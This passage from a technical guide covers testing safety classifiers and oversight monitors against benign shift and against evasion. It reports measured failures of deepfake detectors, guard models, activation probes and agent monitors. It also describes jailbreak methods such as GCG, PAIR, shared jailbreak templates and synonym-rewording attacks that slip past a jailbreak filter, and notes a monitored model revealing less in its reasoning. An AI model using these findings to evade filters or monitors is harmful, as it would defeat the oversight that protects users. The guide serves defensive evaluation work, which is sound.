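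A sweep over many settings avoids this problem, but it can mislead if the results are presented as though each setting were equally common in use. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, tried qualities 95, 75, 50, 30 and 10 and plotted the result for each, which is a good way to find out where a detector breaks down. But three of the five settings are harsher than anything Dell'Anna and colleagues found, so an average over all five would be a poor guide to performance on those services.

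### Results from real services

Most public benchmarks of this kind test detectors of AI-generated images. These images are not necessarily harmful, but the same measurements apply. A miss is an AI-generated image that the detector labels real, and a false alarm is a real photograph that it labels fake.

Dell'Anna and colleagues trained six detectors on images that had not been through any social network, then tested them on images before and after sharing. The following figures, for four of the detectors on Facebook, average their results over eight image generators and two collections of photographs:

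| Detector | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 40% | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| P2G | 9% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| MISLNet | 39% | 24% | 2% | 58% |
| CLIP-D | 7% | 12% | 3% | 11% |

The high miss rates before sharing arose partly because the training data included only two of the eight generators. NPR looks for relations between neighbouring pixels, and after Facebook's processing it labelled almost everything real. Its false alarm rate alone would suggest a slight improvement. MISLNet instead labelled most real photographs fake, so its miss rate alone would suggest that compression had helped. CLIP-D was the most robust. It uses features from a model trained to relate pictures to text. These features depend less on single pixels, and CLIP-D's training included JPEG compression.

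X leaves small images unchanged, which provides a useful control. For two generators whose images were small enough, NPR detected 43% of one's images both before and after sharing, and 41% of the other's before and 42% after. For a third generator, whose larger images X compressed, detection fell from 100% to 62%. This is good evidence that X's processing caused the drop, rather than some other difference between the two test sets.

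A single upload is a mild test, because popular pictures travel further. For their benchmark, RRDataset, Li, Wang and colleagues sent 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images through two to six rounds of sharing on eight services, including WeChat, WhatsApp and Instagram. They also *re-digitised* the images, which means that they scanned or photographed printouts, or photographed the images on a screen or projection. They tested 17 specialised detectors and ten general-purpose AI models that accept images. The table shows misses first and false alarms second:

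| Detector | Original | Shared | Re-digitised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 2% / 12% | 99% / 1% | 98% / 1% |
| DIRE | 10% / 2% | 10% / 2% | 99% / 1% |
| DRCT-ConvB | 6% / 4% | 7% / 5% | 36% / 4% |
| GPT-4o | 4% / 7% | 21% / 10% | 31% / 23% |

SAFE had the fewest misses on untouched images but failed almost completely after sharing. DIRE, which checks how well an image generator can reconstruct a picture, was unaffected by up to six rounds of sharing but useless on photographs of a screen. Good results under one transformation therefore do not carry over to another. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its row is weak evidence of how current general-purpose models would do.

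The benchmark's overall scores weight original, shared and re-digitised images equally. With this weighting, DIRE misses 40% of fakes. It would miss 11% on a hypothetical platform where 19% of images are untouched, 80% have been shared and 1% are photographs of screens or prints. The researchers also chose the number of sharing rounds themselves, for instance giving 15% of the images six rounds. This plausibly imitates how news spreads, but they did not base the proportions on observed traffic.

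### Keeping the comparison fair

Tests need to process harmful and acceptable items in the same way. Pirogov and Artemev, of the identity-verification company Sumsub, tested six detectors on pictures with swapped faces. They measured the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real picture, so guessing gives 50%. SBI, the best of the six on one type of swap, had an AUC of 95.5%. This fell to 85.5% after JPEG compression at quality 75 and to 38.6% after they shrank the fakes to at most 128 pixels.

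However, they processed only the fakes, which would benefit a detector that responds to compression rather than forgery. Compression raised the AUC of another detector, MAT, from 79.7% to 88.1%, and the researchers attribute such gains to compression revealing which images are fake. The same flaw makes SBI's result hard to interpret. An AUC below 50% means that shrunken fakes tended to score lower than full-size photographs, but the photographs' scores might also have fallen if they had been shrunk. The results show that image quality alone can change scores substantially, but they don't show how well SBI separates real from fake on a service that shrinks everything.

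An AUC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, whereas a deployed classifier uses one. The evaluator should fix the threshold before processing the files and count misses and false alarms at that setting. If the operator then chooses a new threshold for compressed images, the changed system needs a new test.

Checking whether a processed image's label still holds is easy when the label depends only on the image's origin. In RRDataset, for example, a photograph of a generated picture still counts as generated. Labels for harmful content need human review, because shrinking a picture may make a hateful tattoo unreadable and cropping may remove a weapon. Reviewers should judge each variant without knowing the classifier's verdict. Otherwise they may look harder at the misses and discard more of them, and the remaining set would no longer represent benign shift.

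Linking each variant to its original makes results more precise. Suppose a classifier misses 50 of 1,000 harmful pictures before compression and 70 of 1,000 afterwards. If the two sets of pictures are unrelated, the increase of 2 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 2.1 points, so it could be chance. If the pictures are the same, and 25 became misses while 5 stopped being misses, the margin is only about 1.1 points, so the increase is unlikely to be chance. Reviewers can also inspect the 25 new misses for a cause.

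### Training on the transformations in the test

Developers often respond to such results by adding processed images to the training data. This is sensible, but a test that uses the same kinds of processing then measures performance on the kinds of changes the classifier was trained on. Li, Tao and colleagues run one test with the compression method and settings used in training and another with varied methods and settings. Only the second resembles a service whose settings the developers do not know.

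Two studies of RRDataset allow a rough comparison of training with and without processed images. Li, Wang and colleagues adapted a detector called CNNSpot to the dataset using unprocessed images, and it missed 28% of unprocessed fakes, 34% of shared ones and 57% of re-digitised ones. In *LITE*, Di Chiara, Teglia and Amerini (2026) trained the same detector on equal numbers of unprocessed, shared and re-digitised images, and it missed 6%, 6% and 4% respectively. The 29-point gap between unprocessed and re-digitised images disappeared, but the training must also have differed in other ways that helped, because misses on unprocessed fakes fell too.

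Di Chiara and colleagues' own system, also called LITE, first estimates which of the three kinds of processing an image has undergone, then passes the image to a model trained for that kind. It was right on 96.7% of 6,000 test images from RRDataset. On the shared images in TrueFake, without further training, it caught at least 95% of the fakes from every generator on every service. But it also labelled as fake about 90% of the real faces in one collection and 15% to 19% of the photographs in the other. Its balanced accuracy, which gives real and fake images equal weight, was about 72%.

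Unfamiliar processing may not be the main reason for the failures on TrueFake, which also contains different photographs and generators. Di Chiara and colleagues suspect that the real faces looked as polished as generated ones because they had already been aligned, cropped and enhanced. Separating these explanations requires a test that changes one thing at a time. The simplest is to leave one service, one range of compression settings and one type of camera out of training, and to report the results for those separately.

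### Generated images instead of photographs

The kinds of pictures people upload also change, independently of any processing by the platform. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined how classifiers for sexual, violent, hateful and other unsafe images perform on AI-generated pictures, when many of the classifiers were trained on photographs. They searched a collection of web images and a gallery of AI-generated ones with 158 unsafe keywords, labelled the results by hand and kept about 10,000 images. Agreement between annotators was 78%, so some apparent classifier errors will reflect disagreement over what is unsafe.

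They report F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, where 1 means no errors:

| Classifier | Training images | Category | Web images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | Real-world | Sexual | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| NudeNet | Real-world | Sexual | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Q16 | Real-world | Violence | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Q16 | Real-world | Shocking | 0.63 | 0.84 |
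| MultiHeaded | AI-generated | Sexual | 0.69 | 0.82 |

The classifiers mostly did better on the kind of image they were trained on, but Q16's result for shocking images shows that this only partly explains the differences. F1 also depends on the proportion of test images that are unsafe, so it can differ between two collections even when both error rates are the same.

A single score can also hide the trade-off between missed images and false alarms. On hateful images, Q16 scored 0.53 and GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, scored 0.42. But GPT-4V missed only 14% of hateful images, while Q16 missed 31%. GPT-4V scored lower because it wrongly flagged 43% of the acceptable images, against 17% for Q16. An operator with enough human reviewers might still prefer GPT-4V.

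Among the classifiers' errors, Qu and colleagues noticed many unsafe pictures that looked like paintings or were arranged as grids of smaller pictures. To test whether these features caused the misses, they took 40 unsafe photographs that the classifiers had detected and made nine variants of each, six with an increasingly strong oil-painting style and three with grids of different sizes. They then checked by hand whether the variants still showed the same content, according to an earlier version of *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024). This check left only 17 of the 40 photographs and their 153 variants in the test.

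The classifiers generally caught fewer variants as the style got stronger and the grid got larger. This supports the explanation, but the experiment exaggerates the size of the effect because it used only originals that the classifiers had got right. Changes could only make the results worse, and even a harmless edit would have made the classifiers miss a few borderline cases. To estimate a benign miss rate, an evaluator should include originals that the classifier already misses.

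### How many images a test needs

The 153 variants carry much less information than 153 separate pictures would. If a classifier misses one crop of a picture, it will probably miss a slightly different crop as well. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between the verdicts on two variants of the same original. It is 0 if the verdicts are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. For *N* variants in total, with *m* from each original, the equivalent number of independent items is:

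effective number = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

If a test set has 100 originals with 10 variants of each, and the correlation among variants of the same original is 0.5, its 1,000 items are worth 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182 independent items. At a measured miss rate of 5%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for 1,000 independent items. With the same correlation, the 153 variants from UnsafeBench would be worth about 31 independent pictures.

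Adding more variants of the same originals soon stops helping. If results for variants of the same original have a correlation of 0.5, 100 originals provide no more information than 200 independent items, however many variants are tested, whereas 500 originals with two variants each provide as much as 667. An evaluator who can run 1,000 tests should therefore use most of them on new originals, with only enough variants to cover the important transformations. Frames from one video also count as variants, so 1,000 frames from ten clips are a small sample.

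The correlation can be estimated from the results if the records link each variant to its original. Results are also correlated among images from the same generator. In TrueFake, one detector caught 94% of the unshared images from the first version of the StyleGAN generator, all of those from the second and none from the third. More images from the first two versions would not have revealed the failure on the third. *REALIS* (2026), a much larger dataset, contains 8.8 million generated images from 42 sources. The number of sources matters more than the number of images for predicting how a detector will do on the next generator.

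A classifier that misses nothing in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If its true miss rate is 1%, it has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching all of 300 independent harmful items, so a test of that size with no misses only rules out rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a test with no misses is 3 divided by the number of independent items. Ruling out a miss rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmful items with no misses.

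The rule requires the effective number, which depends on the correlation between misses, and a test without misses gives no information about that correlation. The cautious choice is to count only the originals. For 100 originals with ten variants each and no misses, the upper limit is then about 3%, rather than the 0.3% obtained by counting all 1,000 variants. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, where the operator may need to show a much lower rate. A test with 300 acceptable pictures could not reliably distinguish a false alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

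## Testing text filters and monitors against ordinary change

Text changes in ordinary use, just as photographs change when a platform compresses them. People reword it, paste it from web pages, translate it, and write it in applications that a classifier's developers never saw. The system around the classifier also changes. A company may update the language model that an activation probe reads, limit the length of a monitor's answers, or give new tools to an *AI agent*, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software. Any of these changes is benign shift as long as nobody chooses it for its effect on the classifier's verdict.

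The paired design from the image tests also works for text, with a fixed threshold and one change at a time. Document length should be one of the changes tested, since some of DeepMind's probes failed on long documents.

### Rewording and formatting

A paraphrase test needs several natural rewordings of each text. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) ran one on six *guard models*, which are language models trained to label text safe or unsafe. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from a hate speech dataset. It then reworded each answer, but not the prompts, and discarded rewordings that it classified as having a different meaning. Each guard model scored every version of an answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the threshold between the two labels.

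The *label flip rate* is the share of original answers for which at least one rewording gets the opposite label. Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for original answers scored as confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) and confidently safe (0.75 or more).

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
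| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous bin are unsurprising, because a small change in score is enough to cross the threshold. Flips from confidently unsafe to safe are more worrying, because each is a missed detection if the answer was harmful.

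These percentages are not miss rates, however. An answer counts as flipped if any one of its rewordings changes the label, so the label flip rate rises with the number of rewordings, just as an attack success rate rises with the number of tries. If each of ten rewordings had an independent 7% chance of changing the label, about 52% of answers would flip at least once. Round values such as 50.00%, 60.00% and 75.00% suggest that some of the unsafe bins held only a few answers. The label flip rate also measures change from the guard model's own first verdict, which may have been wrong. To estimate a benign miss rate, an evaluator should start with texts that people have labelled harmful and count every rewording separately.

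A low flip rate also doesn't prove that a classifier is good, because one that labels everything safe never flips. When Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give all rewordings of a text their average score, flips became rare, but the scores drifted towards "safe" and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell slightly. A more cautious training target left more flips in most bins but raised accuracy for five of the six models.

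The flip rate also depends on which rewordings are tested. When the researchers rewrote answers in legalese, Shakespearean English, melodrama and pirate talk, the untrained guard models changed their verdicts on 6% to 49% of the confidently safe answers, compared with less than 1% for natural rewordings. Pirate talk is rare in ordinary use, so it should have almost no weight in a benign miss rate, while legalese should have more if lawyers use the service.

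Formatting changes are easier to produce, because software can make them without changing the words. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that wraps text in a code block, strips out Markdown (a simple markup for headings, lists and emphasis), or changes the spacing, list style or quotation marks. Users make such changes when they paste text from a word processor or a web page.

Ordinary formatting can cause many of a detector's false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) covers detectors of *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read. At its usual threshold, one detector, PIGuard, raised false alarms on 24.6% of excerpts from software documentation, but on only 5.6% after the researchers removed HTML tables, badges and links. In another test, removing the field names from structured data cut its false alarms from 20.0% to 6.7%, while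 it caught about as many injections as before. But with a threshold that allowed only 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught just 3.0% of the injections, even without the field names.

Formatting changes barely affect some other classifiers. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) tests a probe that looks for agents scoring well on a task without properly doing it. Removing or shuffling the tags that separate the agent's commands from the computer's replies lowered the probe's AUC from 94.7% to 94.1% at worst. Each classifier therefore needs its own test for formatting changes.

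Such a test also needs a control. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) had language models decide whether to block an agent's next step. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74% of the safe steps whose records contained a certain text marker and 0.4% of the others. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the gap alone could not show that the marker caused it. The researchers therefore edited incidental cues in otherwise identical records and compared the results with those of a placebo, a formatting edit that should make no difference. The cue edits changed Haiku's decisions more than the placebo did.

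### New languages and new sources

To test a classifier in other languages, an evaluator can translate harmful and acceptable items and have speakers of each language check the translations. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rate the risk of 49 harmful prompts. The model flagged 41 of them in English and 31 in Spanish.

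The leading models may no longer give unsafe answers more often in less widely documented languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older ten-language test of unsafe answers on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap between languages such as English and Chinese and less widely documented ones such as Swahili and Javanese was at most one percentage point. But the test measured the models' own behaviour, and many safety classifiers are much smaller models, so each classifier still needs testing in the languages its users write.

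A new source of prompts changes wording, format, length and topic all at once. Ordinary tests hide the effect, because developers usually collect several datasets, train on part of each and test on the rest. The test items are new to the classifier, but their sources are not. *Leave-one-dataset-out* testing removes this advantage:

1. Collect labelled datasets from different sources.
2. Set one whole dataset aside.
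3. Train the classifier on all the others.
4. Test it on the dataset set aside.
5. Repeat until every dataset has served as the test once, then report the results for each.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with activation probes and 18 datasets, merging two that were nearly alike. They held about 105,000 texts, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, emails and everyday questions. With ordinary held-out items, a probe on the language model Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 99.7%. With whole datasets held out, the AUC was 91.2%. Across four language models, ordinary testing overstated the AUC by 8 to 16.5 points. Six datasets came with their own test items, which allowed a comparison of accuracy on Llama:

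| Dataset | Ordinary held-out items | Whole dataset held out | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The difference may arise because a probe can learn to recognize which dataset a text came from. The Enron dataset consists entirely of harmless business emails, so a probe trained on some of them can learn that anything formatted like an Enron email is harmless. Its false alarm rate on ordinary test items was 0.8%, while a probe that had never seen Enron emails flagged 17.4% of them. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognizing one of these datasets was enough to label its texts. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a text came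 from 96.6% of the time.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to be shortcuts of this kind, the AUC barely changed, and none of seven standard methods for reducing reliance on the source closed the gap. The two accuracy columns also come from different samples. The AUC of 91.2% pools scores from separately trained probes, and any differences in their scales could account for part of the drop.

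Results for single datasets are more useful than the average. The Llama probe missed 9% of the direct harmful requests in AdvBench and 57% of those in HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of a set of prompt injections aimed at agents, while a probe on a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 2B, caught none. Sets of jailbreaks and injections test static attacks, whereas plain requests and harmless texts test benign shift, so an evaluator should report the two separately.

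Leave-one-dataset-out testing requires retraining the classifier once for every dataset, which takes minutes for a probe but may take too much compute for a large guard model. An outside evaluator usually can't retrain the classifier at all. The closest substitute is to test it on a dataset the developers did not use, ideally one collected after training ended.

### Updates to the underlying model

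A classifier can also fail when the text it checks stays the same. Some classifiers read an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text, and activation probes read similar lists. When the developer updates the language model, the same text produces different numbers, but the classifier still applies what it learned from the old ones.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such an update. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, then added random noise to the embeddings and retested the classifier. Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the same AUC used in the earlier tests. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful items caught against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The noise reduced the AUC from 85% to 50%, the level of guessing. But the classifier's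 average confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8.

The gap between confidence and accuracy arises because the classifier computes its confidence from a score's distance to the threshold, and the noise pushes many scores to the wrong side of the threshold without bringing them closer to it. An operator who watches only average confidence could therefore miss a complete failure.

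The collapse is weak evidence about real updates. The researchers simulated an update with random noise, whereas training changes a model systematically, and they caution that real updates may behave differently. The noise may also have been larger than the one-degree turn of the embedding they describe. By their formula for random noise, a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of the embedding's 896 numbers gives the noise a total length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, while the embedding has a length of 1. That would turn the embedding by about 31 degrees.

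In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested 2,520 combinations of probe, update and position in the model, using real updates to two language models. After quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, AUC fell by at least 5 points in 1.9% of cases. After fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, it fell by that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for refusals were the least.

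But an AUC can stay high while the classifier becomes useless at its threshold. If an update adds the same amount to every score, harmful items still outrank acceptable ones and the AUC does not change, yet many acceptable items may now exceed the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this in 16 updates between publicly released models. They set each threshold for 1% false alarms on the old model and left it alone. Two updates of the language model Mistral 7B had opposite effects:

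| Update | False alarms | Misses | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to instruction-following model | 1.0% to 15.1% | 60% to 21% | 91.7% to 91.1% |
| Instruction-following model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | About 1% to under 0.1% | 26% to 64% | 97.8% to 97.3% |

The false alarm rate rose or fell by at least a factor of two in 11 of 18 tests, and Duan's AUC criteria detected none of these changes. Eight of the 11 were in the first group of tests, where most of the updates turned base models into instruction-following ones, a bigger change than most product updates. In the second group, where the updates were closer to routine ones, the rate changed this much in three of nine tests. The groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the size of the update may not fully explain the difference between them.

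Operators could have found most of these problems with a simple check, which is to keep about 1,000 acceptable prompts, run them through the updated model and count how many score above the old threshold. In a larger set of comparisons from the first group, this check detected 94% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and it also flagged 11% of the other cases. If the target false alarm rate is 1%, about ten of the 1,000 prompts should score above the threshold. The 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the check will miss small changes.

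The same stored prompts can be used to choose a new threshold. This brought false alarms back to about 1% in all nine tests where Shire and Kim tried it, but it does not necessarily restore detection. After the first Mistral update, the probe missed 65% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 60% before the update. Measuring the miss rate also requires labeled harmful prompts. The stored prompts need to be free of harmful ones, because ten high-scoring harmful prompts among 1,000 raised the threshold so much that the probe missed at least 98% of harmful prompts.

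Sahoo and colleagues want developers to retrain their classifiers with every model update. The tests on real updates support remeasuring performance every time, but many probes still worked well enough that retraining them automatically would be wasteful. Duan suggests first trying a less demanding repair, which converts the new model's activations back into the old model's format and needs no labels. It restored the AUC well enough in all 111 cases that needed repair. However, when Shire and Kim tried two versions of this repair, the false alarm rate was far from its target in every test of one version and in about half the tests of the other, so developers need to check the threshold after the repair too.

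### Token limits and tool formats

Some monitors are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. To save money, operators often cap the number of tokens a model may produce, and the hidden text counts towards the cap. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, its visible answer is empty.

Leong asked three such models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the risk of 100 prompts with a single number. With a cap of 16 tokens, none returned a valid score for any prompt. With a cap of 500, each returned valid scores for 99 or 100 prompts and separated harmful from harmless ones perfectly.

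Leong's software scored empty answers as 1.0, the highest risk, so several models appeared to rate everything as dangerous. Leong initially suspected a side effect of their training. If the default had been 0, every harmful prompt would have passed. In both cases the verdict would have come from the code that handles missing values, and the system would have reported no error.

Harmful prompts can need a higher token cap than harmless ones. For o3, Leong estimated that 59 tokens were enough for valid scores on 90% of simple harmless prompts, while harmful prompts with an attack string attached needed 164. An operator who tested only harmless prompts might set the cap at 60 or 70 tokens, but at caps up to 70, o3 returned no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts. The harmful prompts were also longer and stranger, so their harmfulness may not explain the difference. Either way, the evaluator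 should test the actual cap on both kinds of prompt and record "no valid verdict" as a separate outcome. The operator then has to decide what to do with those items, such as block them or send them to a second classifier.

A new tool format can cause similar problems for monitors that approve an agent's actions. An agent might delete a file through a structured request in JSON, a common data format, or through a typed command, with the same effect. *ToolRosetta* (2026) compares monitors' verdicts on identical actions in different formats. TS-Guard, a monitor trained on the JSON form, had a false alarm rate of 7.8% on that form and 29% on the same actions rewritten as typed commands. It also caught 6.6 percentage points more of the harmful actions when they were typed commands, but this did not make up for the extra false alarms. Four of five specialised monitors were unstable in this way,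 while the most capable general-purpose models were not. Another monitor, built on a weaker model, became more permissive.

Some classifiers cannot process the new input. Fomin could not test two widely available filters, Llama Guard and PromptGuard 2, on attacks against agents because neither accepts descriptions of tools. Leaving such inputs out of a test makes the classifier look better than it is, so the test report should list them as not covered.

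### Retesting oversight monitors

A prompt filter's inputs come from users, whose habits mostly change gradually, but an oversight monitor's inputs come from an AI model and can all change on the day the developer releases a new version. The new model may reason more briefly, use different tools or make different mistakes. It may also reveal less in its reasoning, as happened in Google's training run with the misplaced penalty. A monitor that passes a careful test can therefore fail a month later, even with no attacker and no change to the monitor itself.

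Retesting a text monitor after the monitored model changes requires new transcripts, including some in which the new model does something harmful. An unchanged monitor will give about the same results as before on stored transcripts from the old model, however different the new model is. If the new model rarely does anything harmful by itself, testers can instruct it to misbehave, although harmful behaviour on request may look different from the spontaneous kind. Stored prompts are still useful for testing an activation probe, provided that the evaluator runs them through the new model instead of reusing activations saved from the old one.

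*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of how researchers validate AI agents, lists three kinds of change that recur as things to watch: in the agent's memory and the documents it retrieves, in the versions and formats of its tools, and in its workload. Together with the evidence on updates and token limits, this suggests the following schedule:

| Change | What to retest | When |
|---|---|---|
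| New version or fine-tuning of the watched model | Both error rates, on new transcripts or on stored prompts run through the new model | Before release |
| Quantisation of the watched model | False alarms on about 1,000 stored prompts, misses on a smaller harmful set | Before the switch |
| New model, instructions or token limit for the monitor | Share of valid verdicts, then both error rates on the whole test set | Before the switch |
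| New tool or tool format | Both error rates on the same actions in the old and new formats | Before agents can use it |
| New language, customer group or document source | Both error rates on a newly labelled sample | In the first days of use |
| No known change | Both error rates on a random sample of recent traffic | Every three months, or sooner if live scores drift |

The three-month interval is a rule of thumb. New hardware probably doesn't need its own row, because when Shire and Kim ran the same model on two types of graphics processor, the average false alarm rate changed by less than 1% of its value. Operators who rent a monitor from another company also need to know when that company updates it, since an update can change the monitor's verdicts.

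### Checking that a reworded prompt is still harmful

Rewording a text can remove its harm. In one of Pinneri and Louizos's examples, Llama Guard scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21, or unsafe, and the rewording "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. The rewording reads like ordinary security advice, so the higher score seems right, but the test would count the change as a flip.

The most reliable check is for two people to compare each rewording with its original, without seeing the classifier's verdict, and answer two questions. Does it still say or ask for the same thing, and does it still break the rule that the original broke? A third person can settle disagreements. If there are too many rewordings to read, reviewers can check a random sample and estimate how far the bad ones distort the result:

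measured miss rate = (1 − *c*) × *m* + *c* × *a*

Here *c* is the share of rewordings that are no longer harmful, *a* is the share of those that the classifier labels acceptable, and *m* is the true miss rate. If *c* is 4%, *a* is 95% and *m* is 3%, the measured miss rate is 6.7%, more than twice the true rate.

Using another model to check whether rewordings keep their meaning saves time but introduces new errors. Pinneri and Louizos tested their judge on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had already rated for similarity. At the similarity threshold they chose, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had the same meaning, and it accepted only 57% of the pairs that did. The share of accepted rewordings that kept their meaning may have been higher in the actual test, because most of the rewordings it checked were probably good. If 80% of them were good, about 96% of those it accepted would be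 too. Even the remaining 4% would affect the label flip rate, because one bad rewording is enough to cause a flip. If each answer has ten accepted rewordings, about a third of the answers would have at least one bad one.

A stricter judge wrongly accepts fewer pairs but discards nearly all the valid ones. When Pinneri and Louizos counted only the judge's most confident decisions, 92% of the accepted pairs were correct, but these made up just 6.5% of all valid pairs. The accepted pairs probably contain the rewordings closest to the original text, which would make the test too easy.

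The model that writes the rewordings can also distort the test. Leong asked a model to rephrase 20 harmful prompts, and it refused eight. GPT-5.1 flagged 11 of the 12 rephrased prompts, or 92%. Counting the eight refusals as rephrased prompts would have lowered the measured detection rate to 55%. Excluding the refusals can create a different bias, because the model may have refused the most plainly harmful prompts.

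A judge that is asked directly whether a text is harmful is itself a safety classifier, and its answers depend on the wording of its instructions as well as the style of the text. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the same judge labeled between 13.3% and 37.5% of one model's answers harmful, depending on which of 12 versions of the instructions it received. If the judge misses the same kinds of harmful text as the classifier under test, it will discard the rewordings that the classifier wrongly lets through, and the measured miss rate will be too low. People should check samples of both the rewordings the judge discarded and those it kept.

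## Testing against people who try to evade the classifier

A test for ordinary change needs a representative sample of content. A test for evasion needs an opponent, and a weak opponent makes any classifier look strong. An evaluator can reduce that risk by following six steps:

1. State the attacker's goal, knowledge, feedback and budget.
2. Start with unaltered harmful items and published attacks, which set a floor.
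3. Have skilled people or programs attack the whole deployed system and revise their attempts in response to it.
4. Check that every version that gets through is still harmful.
5. Plot the share of items beaten against the budget spent.
6. Record the effort that found nothing as well as the effort that succeeded.

### What the attacker wants and has

Security researchers call the statement in the first step a *threat model*. For a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, an invented one might look like this:

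| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Usable help with each of 100 listed cyberattacks |
| Knowledge | The filter's public documentation, but no copy of the filter |
| Feedback | Whether the service refuses, but no scores |
| Budget | 200 queries per cyberattack, 40 hours of work, $500 and five accounts |

A filter can stop attackers with one goal but not those with another. Cunningham and colleagues asked their red teamers for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone who needs only one of those answers has an easier task, so a filter that resists universal jailbreaks may still not stop them.

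Testers should have the same knowledge of the classifier, and the same feedback from it, that real attackers can get. If anyone can download the classifier, the test should assume that attackers have a copy. If the service only refuses or answers, testers who see the classifier's exact scores have an advantage over real attackers. Giving testers those scores can be a sensible precaution, since attackers may find another source of feedback, but evaluators should mention it when they report the results.

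An attacker's budget can be measured in several units, such as computation or queries to the target, and an attack may use little of one and a lot of another. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GCG, a program that works out a prompt on the attacker's own copy of a model. With its usual settings, GCG runs that copy about 256,000 times for each request and then sends the target a single query. Other methods need little computation but send many similar queries, which an operator can notice. If the operator closes an account after ten flagged attempts, an attacker who expects 200 flagged attempts needs 20 accounts.

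The cost of jailbreaking a model is a useful measure for comparing defences. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted its attempts.

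### Static attacks and the unaltered items

Published attacks take very little effort to run, and real attackers will try them first. A classifier that fails against them needs no further testing until its developers repair it. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, especially if the developers have seen the same attacks.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak filter that compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and with summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaking. A second part checks the model's answers. The system caught every prompt that used AIM or DevMode, two widely shared jailbreak templates, but its known prompts included the public collection that the paper cites as the source of both. It caught only 70% to 77% of prompts from PAIR, a program that rewrites each request in response to the target model's answers. PAIR had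 been run against the models without the filter, so even these prompts were static attacks on it.

Chang and colleagues also ran what they call an adaptive attack. They took 1,440 jailbreak prompts and had a language model replace words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds. After each round they checked how closely the prompt resembled the known jailbreaks, and they stopped once the similarity fell below the filter's threshold. The results were lower than for the original prompts:

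| Prompts | Got past the input filter | Also drew a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Reworded | 3.3% | 1.4% |

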